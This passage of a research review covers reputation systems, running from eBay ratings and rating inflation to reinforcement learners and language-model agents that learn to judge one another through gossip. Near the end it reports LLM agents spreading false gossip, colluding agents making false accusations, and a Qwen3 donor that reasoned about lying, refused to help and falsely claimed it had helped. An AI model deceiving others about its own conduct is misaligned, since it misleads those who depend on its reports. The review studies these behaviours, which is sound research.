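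They then tested two remedies in laboratory markets with 192 students, where sellers chose the quality of what they delivered. Under the old rules, traders realised 47% of the possible gains. Adding a detailed rating that only buyers could give, and that sellers couldn't see individually, raised this share by 27%. When both sides' ratings were instead hidden until each had decided whether to leave one, the increase was 16%, which was not statistically significant, and the proportion of buyers who left a rating fell from 80% to 68%.

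eBay added detailed, anonymous seller ratings in spring 2007 and kept the old ratings alongside them. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed marks, those who also left a negative open rating met retaliation 46.8% of the time. Those who left a positive open rating met it 0.4% of the time. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest marks hid them in this way. The new channel therefore collected complaints that the old one missed, although the old ratings barely changed.

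The evidence on sales is harder to assess because the underlying data are confidential at eBay's request. Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on the redesign, report that sellers with good detailed scores became more likely to sell their goods and sellers with poor scores less likely.

### Inflation without retaliation

Hiding ratings until both sides have finished prevents direct retaliation, but ratings can still lose their meaning. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market that hid ratings in this way. Employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

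Better work could explain some of the rise in star ratings. To separate it from falling standards, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text became more positive, but much less so than the stars. They attribute more than half of the rise over six years to lower standards. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more, so the figure depends on the analysis.

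The platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. The platform later collected private scores on a numerical scale, and these fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose.

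After ten months of private feedback, the platform began showing employers averages of these scores, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, though the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain the rise, since the raters were nearly anonymous. Some employers told the platform that they didn't want to harm the worker.

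Filippas and colleagues explain that the effect builds up because a rating is bad if it is low compared with the ratings others get. As employers avoid giving two stars, three stars starts to harm a worker, and employers then avoid that too. Raters are more reluctant to give a bad rating the more it matters to the person rated.

### The case for a centre and the case against it

The strongest argument for a central scorekeeper is that it gets agents to agree on each other's reputations, because cooperation under stern judging collapses when they disagree. But in Kawakatsu and colleagues' gossip model, it can be enough for agents to take about a third of their verdicts from the centre.

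A central scorekeeper also gives donors information about recipients they have never met. This matters most when recipients gain only slightly more from help than donors give up. But a database covers only what people report, and the gaps on eBay were systematic because buyers had most reason to stay silent about the sellers most likely to retaliate. Separate, one-sided ratings fill some of these gaps.

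Agents can also correct a mistake in a central record once, whereas a correction to scattered memories has to reach every agent who holds the wrong opinion. But traders can abuse the correction procedure. eBay removed ratings if both parties agreed, which gave sellers a reason to answer a negative rating with one of their own and then offer to withdraw both. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that in laboratory markets, the option to withdraw negative feedback distorted ratings and reduced trust. An appeal to a third party who examines the evidence would avoid this bargaining.

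A central scorekeeper also spreads its biases to everyone. A larger panel averages out independent errors, but it doesn't help Ana if all the members share a prejudice against her. The assessment rule determines whether other agents can make up for this. Suppose Carla knows that Ana's bad label is wrong. Under stern judging, Carla loses her own good label if she helps Ana, but under simple standing she keeps it, so she can use what she knows to reduce the harm to Ana.

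The risk of capture is harder to address, because the owner of the record controls much of the evidence that outsiders need to check it, as eBay did with its sales data. Opening the record to inspection helps. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers could see a worker's whole rating history, not just the average. But an open record doesn't protect against raters who collude or invent identities.

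The last objection to a central scorekeeper is that the whole system depends on it. Suppose its broadcast stops in a population that uses stern judging, and observers misjudge 1% of acts. If each observer then re-judges every agent once per period on a separately chosen act, the earlier equation for independent opinions implies that cooperation falls from 99% to about 54% within seven periods. Under simple standing, it falls only to about 91%. This leaves more time to restore the broadcast, although unconditional helpers can start to spread in the meantime.

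## Can learning agents arrive at a shared reputation rule?

In nearly all the models so far, agents start with an assessment rule, and the question is whether cooperation under it will last. Agents that learn might instead work out from experience what deserves a good reputation. A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that have brought more reward. The simplest version, Q-learning, keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each situation. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

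In evolutionary models, agents can copy others that are doing better, but a Q-learner learns only from its own rewards. It also starts with no information about what reputations are for, whereas a language-model agent's training text includes a great deal about good and bad conduct.

### Learning what a label is worth

Anastassacos and colleagues began with the easier half of the problem by imposing stern judging centrally on ten Q-learners, who had to learn only whom to help. The two labels, 0 and 1, had no built-in meaning. The learners trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, and one label in a thousand was assigned incorrectly.

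When the benefit of help was ten times its cost, the learners reached about 40% cooperation. At five times the cost, they did barely better under stern judging than under an assessment rule known to be useless. Evolutionary models of ten agents with the same rule and payoffs predict about 70% cooperation.

Cooperation was stable in this setting, but the learners did not reach it. Geng and colleagues show that learners can sustain the cooperative strategy of each of the leading eight if they always see reputations and γ, the weight on the next round's payoff, is greater than c/b. Here γ was 0.99 and c/b was 0.2. Early in training, agents help more or less at random, so a good label brings no extra help. Each learner therefore finds that refusing gives it a higher payoff, and all of them are refusing before any could learn to use the labels.

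Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed discriminators. Once these made up 20% of the population, the others reliably learned to discriminate too. This matches the c/b threshold calculated earlier for stern judging, which is one in five at these payoffs. The calculation also implies that one in ten would be enough if the benefit doubled, but the experiment didn't test this because it used only one benefit value.

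The fixed agents also determine what the labels mean. Under stern judging, a population can cooperate fully if all agents help those with label 1 and refuse those with label 0. The reverse convention works equally well if all agents share it, and everyone then ends up with label 0.

This matters for a second remedy, a self-play reward, which adds to each learner's payoff what it would earn against a copy of itself. By itself, it raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some learners adopted one convention and some the other. With 5% fixed discriminators as well, cooperation reached at least 90%. (The published formula and the accompanying text give opposite meanings to the weight on the self-play reward, so the best values don't tell us how much of it the learners needed.)

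Geng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, the assessment rule was still imposed, but learners that started by refusing everyone reached the cooperative strategy of each of the leading eight without fixed agents or extra rewards. Learners can escape universal refusal by chance because they update their estimates from a limited batch of encounters. An unusual batch can make helping look better than it is for long enough that others respond. Reputation turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and in that game Geng and colleagues find that such escapes become exponentially rarer as batches grow. Differences in batch size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but their learners also differ in other ways.

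High cooperation among learners does not prove that reputation works. Geng and colleagues also found that Q-learners can keep helping each other in the one-shot donation game without reputations, if their initial estimates of the value of helping are high enough and they explore too little to correct them. This can happen whenever the rate of random exploration is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 55% for b = 5 and c = 1. An experiment on reputation therefore needs a comparison group of learners without it.

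### Learning to judge as well

Learning the assessment rule is the harder half of the problem. Anastassacos and colleagues removed the central rule and had a randomly chosen third agent label both participants after each encounter. This judge could learn any of the sixteen rules that consider the act and the partner's label. It earned nothing for judging, and any later benefit to it depended on how agents it might never meet treated the participants it had labelled.

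Without help, the learners soon refused to cooperate with anyone, so there was nothing useful for a label to record. Even when half the population were fixed discriminators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%.

In that last case, the learners did usually arrive at a shared rule. About 75% of the time they settled on image scoring, which labels every act of help good and every refusal bad, rather than on stern judging. Anastassacos and colleagues call this outcome a stable equilibrium. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which image scoring gives discriminators an incentive to help refusers. The incentive may have had little effect here, since few agents had bad labels when most were helping, and half the population could not change its behaviour anyway.

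*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why learners find reputation difficult. Ana's act towards Ben affects her later payoff only through Ben's rating of her and Carla's response to that rating. Ordinary learning methods have to estimate this effect from rewards that also depend on many other agents' acts, and they often end up with the same response to every partner.

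Lin and colleagues instead have the learner build its own models of how others rate and respond, using only public observations, and then calculate the effect of each act through those models. In their game, an agent can give any amount of help between nothing and the maximum. For the single chain from Ana through Ben to Carla, the calculation is

$$\text{change in Ana's payoff per unit of help} = -c + b \times \frac{\text{rise in Ana's rating}}{\text{unit of help}} \times \frac{\text{rise in Carla's help}}{\text{unit of rating}}$$

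If b = 5, c = 1 and both fractions are one half, Ana gains 1.25 and gives up 1 for each unit of help she provides, so she should help. The full method adds up all such chains, including those that involve Ana's ratings of others.

A single learner using this method, placed among agents that already followed a graded version of simple standing or stern judging, learned when to help and how to rate others. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would give. Four other learning methods failed whenever the right response depended on context. So an agent can learn to judge in context if all the agents around it already do, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether a whole population of such learners could agree on a rule from scratch.

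### Paying agents to have a good reputation

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) designed LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), one of the four methods that failed this test, for a different setting. In their paper, *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 400 agents sit on a square grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two refusers get 0. If only one cooperates, the refuser gets T, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets S, which is less than 0. Each agent takes a single action towards all four neighbours at once.

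An LR2 agent has two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, and the other gives each neighbour a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and it learns from the following reward instead of its actual payoff r:

$$r\,[\beta + (1-\beta)P]$$

An agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, and one with the worst reputation keeps only a share β of it.

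The method trains the rating network by letting the neighbours adjust their behaviour to the ratings they received, then comparing what the rater earns from each neighbour with its average over all four. (The printed formula adds these differences together, which always gives zero, so the program presumably handles each neighbour separately.) A penalty discourages an agent from rating a neighbour differently from the neighbour's other raters. Cooperation was highest when Ren and colleagues gave this penalty a fifth of the maximum weight they tried, and lower when they gave it no weight or the maximum.

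A short calculation shows how much the scaled reward matters. With T = 1.30 and S = −0.33, a cooperator whose reputation is 1 gets 1 from each cooperating neighbour and −0.33 from each of the others, while a refuser whose reputation is 0 gets 1.30β from each cooperating neighbour. The table shows how many cooperating neighbours an agent needs before it does better by cooperating, alongside the cooperation that Ren and colleagues observed at the same β and T.

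| β | Cooperating neighbours needed | Cooperation with LR2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 15% |

With unscaled payoffs, an agent does better by refusing to cooperate, even if all four neighbours cooperate. Scaling the payoffs therefore changes the game into one in which cooperation can leave an agent better off. The agents still have to learn who deserves a good rating, but they do not have to learn that a good rating is worth having.

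Agents that could see reputations but learned from their actual payoffs cooperated 95% of the time in a mild dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1) and never in a harder one (T = 1.3, S = −0.3), where LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. The method also depends on nearly all agents using the scaled reward. With T = 1.3 and β = 0.6, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of agents learned only from their actual payoffs, and to zero when 30% did. Owners who can choose their agents' rewards have good reason to use the actual payoffs instead of the scaled reward.

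The LR2 agents did converge on similar judgements. They gave refusers ratings close to 0 and cooperators about 0.75 or more, which amounts to image scoring. Ren and colleagues also ran the experiment with fixed assessment rules, and image scoring came very close to the learned one:

| Assessment rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with LR2 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
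| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules, but simple standing does better at the two highest temptations. We also shouldn't read much into the zeros for stern judging. Rules that take the partner into account were designed for donors who can choose how to treat each partner. Here, an agent with one good neighbour and one bad one has to treat both the same way, so it breaks the rule whatever it does.

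Cooperation also depended on the number of partners. On a grid, it was 97% or less with three neighbours, depending on the temptation, and practically zero with eight. When agents met random opponents, they cooperated at least 98% of the time with one or four opponents per round, and never with eight. Ren and colleagues attribute LR2's success partly to clusters of cooperators that protect each other, but clusters can't be necessary if agents cooperate more with a few random opponents. The collapse with eight is harder to explain. The scaled reward requires the same proportion of cooperating neighbours as before, so the incentives are no worse. Perhaps agents with many partners can't tell which of their ratings made a difference.

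### Learning from payoffs alone

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that LR2 punishes the wrong agents. With β = 0.5, a cooperator that loses 0.3 because its partner refuses to cooperate gets a reward of −0.3 if its reputation is perfect, but only −0.15 if its reputation is 0. Exploitation therefore hurts respected agents more, and it is most common early in training, when agents most need encouragement to cooperate.

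The arithmetic is right, but the scaling also reduces what refusers gain, and the net effect depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, with ratings from 0 to 1 as in the original LR2, cooperation among cooperators pays if b − c > βb, or

$$\beta < 1 - \frac{c}{b}$$

Song and colleagues used b = 0.5. When c is 0.1, β can be up to 0.8, but when c is 0.3, it has to be below 0.4. They set β at 0.5, which is too high when c is 0.3, and report that LR2 struggled in the more extreme dilemmas, as the condition predicts.

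Their own method, COOPER, pays no bonus for a good reputation. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0, and no score means "good" in advance. A round then goes as follows:

1. A gossip network combines the agent's scores with those its neighbours report.
2. An action network looks at the partner's score and decides whether to help.
3. An interaction network revises the partner's score, using what both of them did in their last two meetings.

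During training, the action network receives the revised score instead of the old one, so any change in how the agent scores its partner also changes how likely it is to help. If a change in scoring leads to decisions with higher rewards, the program can reinforce it directly. The plain Q-learners failed because judges got no reward for judging well, but with this training, learning to judge becomes part of learning to get higher rewards in the game.

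COOPER also has an optional term that pulls an agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average. Song and colleagues used this term when they placed a single learner among scripted agents. They set its weight to zero when all the agents were learning together, so any agreement among those learners arose without it.

The single learner did well. In one test, the nine scripted agents refused by default but helped anyone they rated above 0.5. Without the learner, they would never have started helping one another. The learner helped them until they rated it highly enough to help in return. Its good opinion of them then spread through gossip, and they started helping one another. In a mixed population, the learner helped unconditional cooperators slightly less than it helped other agents, since they would help it anyway. It did not refuse them altogether, presumably because agents who did care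 how it behaved would have heard about it.

Results were weaker when all agents learned together. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, ten agents reached 73% cooperation on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. With the same amount of training, 30 agents reached 40% and 60 agents reached 34%. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to cross the larger networks. The starting scores mattered just as much, although they carry no information about anyone:

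| Starting scores, ten agents | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 73% |
| All −1 | 56% |
| Random | 48% |
| All 1 | 38% |

Removing the gossip network lowered cooperation considerably, and removing the interaction network prevented it altogether. It makes sense that gossip was less essential, since agents can only pass on what one of them has found out.

Whether these agents learned a shared reputation rule depended on the network. When every agent was linked to every other, all ten converged on the same rule. On the scale-free network, hubs and agents with few links learned different rules, but cooperation was higher than on the fully connected network.

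The agents did agree on a strange rule, under which they tended to refuse partners they had just cooperated with and help those they had just refused. Song and colleagues illustrate it with two agents. Each lowers its opinion of the other by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps when its opinion is above −0.3 and refuses when it is below −0.6. If both opinions start at 0, both agents help and gain 0.2 each, then both refuse and gain nothing, and the cycle repeats. They average 0.1 per round, half of what they would get by always helping.

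In this example, an agent's "opinion" of its partner is just a record of its own last move. Song and colleagues argue that the rule is still a stable equilibrium, because an agent that refuses once out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3 when it helps a partner who refuses, for a total of 0.2, the same as it would have earned by keeping to the pattern. But the argument covers only a single refusal. An agent that always refuses gets 0.5 every second round, because its partner keeps alternating, so it averages 0.25 per round instead of 0.1. The trained networks respond to more of the history than this simplified version does and may resist such a partner better, but the example gives no reason to think so.

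It also isn't clear how much of this is indirect reciprocity. With ten agents and 50 rounds per episode, each pair meets five or six times, and the interaction network uses that pair's history. The agents could be taking turns with familiar partners, which requires no reputation.

### Changing how far opinions travel

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, kept the assessment rules fixed and asked how widely agents should share their opinions. Each agent forms opinions between −1 and 1 from what it sees, then replaces its opinion of each other agent with the average opinion among agents within a set radius. At radius zero, opinions stay private, and with an unlimited radius everyone ends up with the same opinion of a given agent. The learners can see these opinions when they choose an action. Each round, they also receive a bonus equal to their own reputation, which is the whole population's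 recent average opinion of them.

In the first experiment, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five, each choosing one action towards the whole group. Two cooperators get 2 each, two refusers get 1 each, and a refuser who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Observers approve of anyone who cooperates, but condemn a refusal only if they cooperated themselves. Agents without reputation learned to refuse, while those with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited. Wu and Silva do not report a private condition for this game.

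The bonus is enough to explain this result. Refusing gains an agent 1 whatever its tablemates do, but the best possible reputation is worth 2 more per round than the worst. Among cooperators, a steady cooperator therefore earns 2 + 1 = 3 and a steady refuser earns 3 − 1 = 2, even if nobody treats them differently. The bonus also helps cooperation start. Where everyone refuses, no one gets rated, so a lone cooperator gives up 1, gains up to 1 in approval, and roughly breaks even. The Q-learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained had no such support.

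Wu and Silva suggest that the radius made little difference because tables changed every round, so agents soon saw much of the population for themselves. A simpler reason may be that when everybody adopts the average opinion, the average stays the same, so wide sharing hardly changes the bonus. In theory, gossip sustains cooperation by bringing opinions into agreement, but this game rewards agents for their average reputation whether or not others agree about them.

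Opinions played a larger part in the second experiment, which used a game called Harvest. Ten agents move around a grid collecting apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in a patch that has been stripped bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. Observers condemn an agent that takes one of the last two apples in view and approve of one that leaves it alone. They condemn everyone they see in a place with no apples left. They also condemn firing at an agent with a good reputation, but not at one with a bad reputation.

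Without reputation, the average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the patches. With reputation, the average harvest was above 110 at every radius. Wider sharing increased the harvest further and spread it more evenly over the episode, which means the agents were leaving enough apples for the patches to grow back. When opinions stayed private, the timing of the harvest varied widely between runs.

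Sharing opinions with everyone also made the harvest less equal. Agents in this condition aimed their beams most consistently at those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva's explanation is that an agent with a bad reputation becomes a target for the whole population and spends so much time out of play that it has little chance to recover. This is plausible, but the averages they report don't show whether the same agents were removed repeatedly. With a sharing radius of 5, agents divided the apples about as equally as they did with private opinions, and the harvest was nearly as sustainable as with unlimited sharing.

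These results are a good argument for limiting who can read a reputation, but a weaker one for doing without a central scorekeeper, because every condition has one. Even when opinions stay private, something has to collect every agent's opinion of Ana, average them and reward her based on the result. The rule about firing beams depends on the same average, so observers need a population-wide score to judge what they see. A fully private condition would reward agents only through how others treat them.

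### One witness and a choice of partners

Agents don't need to agree on an assessment rule if they don't judge each other. Leung, Turrini and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, trained Q-learners that remember only the last action they saw each of the other agents take. In every round, each agent picks a partner, who can't decline, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 1. The agents learn whom to pick and how to treat them, and no reward depends on reputation.

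With 30 agents who knew only what others had done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose above 40% when both agents learned from the choice of partner, not only the one that made it. Adding one randomly chosen witness to each game raised it above 90%. With 50 agents and one witness it was about 85%, and a second witness raised it above 90% again.

In a population of 30, only three agents know what happened in any given game, and two of them were playing. Murase and Hilbe proved that when about one agent witnesses each act, no assessment rule can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable in the donation game. Leung and colleagues' agents are better placed because they choose their partners. No outcome of a game has a negative payoff, so being picked can only add to an agent's total, and agents that always cooperate get picked most. A good record therefore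 benefits an agent even if only a few others act on it and they have seen different things.

Witnessing also leads agents to pick more partners. Without witnesses, an agent picked only about 1.5 different partners per episode on average, because it knew hardly anyone else, and it was unprepared when one of them started refusing to cooperate. With witnesses, it picked about 4.3. Agents then increasingly learned to copy whatever they had last seen their partner do, which made refusing less profitable, and former refusers began to cooperate. With more random experimentation or faster learning, however, more agents cooperated unconditionally, the population became easier to exploit, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

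Witnesses judge an agent by its last observed act, as image scoring does, so they will again think badly of an agent for refusing to cooperate with a defector. The damage is limited here because only one bystander sees each game, and its next observation of the agent replaces the previous one.

Witnesses in this model see events for themselves, so nobody can lie to them, but agents that rely on gossip can be deceived. Song and colleagues assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, as do Wu and Silva. In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues let ten COOPER agents manipulate what they told their neighbours, and cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. They suggest that each agent could keep a trust score for every neighbour and update it by comparing the neighbour's past gossip with what the agent later saw, but they have not yet tested this.

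## Does reputation sustain cooperation among language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a large language model and acts on the reply. Unlike the reinforcement learners, it starts with some understanding of what a reputation is for, and it can explain its judgement of another agent in words. For example, "Ana refused Dan, who has refused everyone else this week" gives readers a reason to excuse Ana that the label "bad" would leave out.

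These advantages make experiments harder to interpret. Models differ in what they treat as good conduct, so two of them can draw different conclusions from the same message. An agent may also help because its training text favours helping, regardless of whether a good reputation benefits it. We can therefore conclude little from a high rate of cooperation until we know how the same agents behave without reputation and when a good reputation brings no benefit.

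Early work did not settle whether reputation sustains cooperation among language-model agents. In *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game in which strategies evolved. Cooperation could emerge, but Zhu, Lin and colleagues object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that it depended on favourable starting conditions, that the study covered few models, and that agents had centralised access to each other's past interactions. The game also had a known end, so purely self-interested agents had no reason to help.

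### ALIGN: gossip in a public log

Zhu and colleagues designed their own system, ALIGN, to test agents that care only about themselves. Nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The prompt tells each agent that it is rational and far-sighted and that only its own payoff counts. An encounter has four steps:

1. The program pairs two agents that have not met before and makes one of them the donor.
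2. The donor sees both agents' resources, its own history and a log of every message so far, then helps or refuses.
3. The recipient, who is the only witness, chooses a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor.
4. The message stays in the log permanently, and every agent can read it.

The comparison agents decide in the same way but without reading or writing messages. Zhu and colleagues ran each of eight models five times. A run lasts 36 encounters, the number of pairs nine agents can form, so each agent gives at most four times.

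In ALIGN, judging is decentralised but storage is centralised. Each recipient writes its own verdict and each reader decides how to interpret it, but there is a single log, which every agent reads in full. The setting has the same structure as an online marketplace with public reviews, although Zhu and colleagues call it fully decentralised.

The table shows how often donors helped. In the first two columns, the prompt says that the game goes on indefinitely and that each round counts for 99% as much as the one before (γ = 0.99). In the third, it says that the game ends after exactly 36 rounds. In the last, it says that the game goes on indefinitely but that each round counts for a tenth as much as the one before (γ = 0.1).

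| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
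| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Averaged over the eight models, cooperation rises from 6% without gossip to 86% with it. The first two columns are enough to show that gossip causes this increase, but not why.

### Would they have helped anyway?

The last two columns help to answer that, because in both of them a good reputation is worth less than it costs. Suppose donors help everyone except agents that someone has reported for refusing. An agent that always helps, and alternates between giving and receiving, can then expect the following from its next turn as donor onwards:

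$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping is worth about 198 when γ is 0.99, 2 when γ is 0.5, and −0.5 when γ is 0.1. Agents also lose the incentive to help if they know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so there is no reputation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

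o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on behave almost exactly as this calculation recommends. They help when a good name pays and practically never otherwise. When γ was 0.5, the DeepSeek agent even estimated the value of cooperating at "approximately 2" in its written reasoning, which is the right answer.

GPT-4o mini behaves quite differently. Gossip raises its cooperation from 36% to 99%, so the prospect of a public message clearly affects its behaviour. But it helps just as often when a good reputation brings it no benefit. Perhaps its training text associates being talked about with behaving well. In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with five agents, GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it, so reputation accounts for at most a few percentage points.

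Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it serves their interests, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. The control columns mostly support this, although Kimi-K2, which they count as a reasoning model, helped about half the time when γ was 0.1. With gossip, the two groups cooperate at similar rates, averaging 87% for chat models and 85% for reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because the same model can be run with thinking on or off. Thinking made it more discriminating when the future counted for little, but had few other effects in this game.

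The prompts may have helped the agents look strategic. In the main open-ended games, they included a hint to check whether a single deviation would raise the agent's payoff, which is the textbook method for such games. Removing this hint left the average at 83%, but individual models changed a lot, with Gemini rising from 60% to 91% and LLaMA falling from 94% to 58%. With only five runs per model, much of this could be noise, so small differences are a poor basis for ranking the models.

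A market game shows why results with reputation should be compared with results without it. Six sellers chose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers could buy a customised product, which was the better choice only if quality was high. With DeepSeek-V3.1 thinking, public reviews raised high-quality supply from 11% to 99% and customised purchases from 8% to 95%. With o4-mini, reviews barely changed high-quality supply, which was 82% without them and 83% with them, but customised purchases rose from 27% to 72%, presumably because buyers could now find out that sellers usually supplied high quality.

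### Who excuses a justified refusal?

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that gossip can sustain cooperation whenever γ is at least c/b. Their strategy is to help anyone with a clean record, refuse anyone with a reported refusal forever, and report truthfully. This is image scoring with permanent punishment, and it has the same problem as image scoring. A donor does better by helping a recipient with a bad record than by refusing and having the recipient truthfully report it. The proof covers what donors gain by deviating only when the recipient's record is clean.

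A rule that excuses justified refusals would fix this, and a written message can explain why a refusal was justified. But in ALIGN the recipient writes the message, so Dan, whom Ana refused, would have to explain that he deserved it. Readers can still look Dan up in the log and excuse Ana themselves.

We don't know how reliably reputation sustains cooperation among language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to help, and the others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. But the greedy agent never posted anything, so donors could refuse it without the usual risk of punishing a defector, which is getting a bad report in return.

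### Words or numbers?

If context is what makes verbal gossip effective, agents should do worse when they can post only a 0 or a 1. Zhu and colleagues tried this in the open-ended donation game, with and without telling everyone that 1 means approval and 0 a warning. These are the averages over the eight models:

| What the recipient can post | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| 0 or 1, with no agreed meaning | 43% |
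| 0 or 1, with an agreed meaning | 77% |
| A message in one of five tones | 86% |

Most of the benefit comes from a signal that everyone understands. When the signals had no agreed meaning, o4-mini cooperated 20% of the time, compared with 99% when they did. In one encounter without an agreed meaning, the donor reasoned that nobody could enforce reciprocity with uninterpreted signals, although the recipient used 0 for a refusal, as one would expect. The Q-learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained also struggled to settle on what 0 and 1 meant. Language models can skip that stage if they communicate in words, because a word like "praise" already has a meaning.

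Zhu and colleagues' claim that binary signals cannot fully substitute for natural language seems too strong. Four of the eight models did worse with agreed digits than with messages, and Qwen3 dropped the most, from 69% to 36%. But these four models' results varied so much between runs that no single drop is clear on its own, and the other four models did at least as well with digits. Words can also add little in this game, because every act is either help or refusal and every agent faces the same payoffs. Explanations might matter more where observers need to know why an agent failed to deliver.

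### False gossip

Some ALIGN agents posted false messages without being told to. A Gemini agent thanked Jack for cooperating just after he had refused to. A Qwen3 agent condemned a donor who had helped it, and advised everyone to withhold cooperation from him until he changed his behaviour. These messages may not be lies, since neither agent had an evident reason to deceive and misreading the prompt would produce the same messages. Cooperation in the main experiments persisted despite such messages.

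Zhu and colleagues then planted two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared public reports with their own experience, discounted made-up accusations and helped the colluders less. This is encouraging, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how much help the ordinary agents withheld from one another because of the accusations.

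Letting donors post their own version of events did much more damage. Recipients still reported what happened, so readers sometimes saw two conflicting accounts.

| Model | Cooperation without self-reports | Cooperation with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 73% | 88% |
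| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, and it collapsed in three of the eight models. LLaMA's reports were truthful exactly as often as it helped, as they would be if it always claimed to have helped. A Qwen3 donor wrote in its reasoning that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that readers might not know whom to believe in the first round, so it refused to help and claimed that it had. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that most models still cooperated. The results also mean that, at least with weaker models, a designer could break a working system by adding a seemingly fair right of reply.

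### RepuNet: private scores and cut ties

ALIGN agents cannot choose their partners or meet the same one twice. In RepuNet they can do both. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 agents running GPT-4o mini a private database each. (MASs are multi-agent systems.) An agent stores a verbal description and a score from −1 to 1 for itself and for each agent it has an opinion of. After an encounter, it

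- revises its partner's reputation and its own,
- decides whether to keep the partner as a possible future partner,
- decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom.

The listener rates how credible the gossip is, based on the speaker's reputation and how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable. It then revises its opinion of the absent agent and may cut ties with that agent, but it cannot form a new tie on hearsay alone. The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, with no formula for updating scores.

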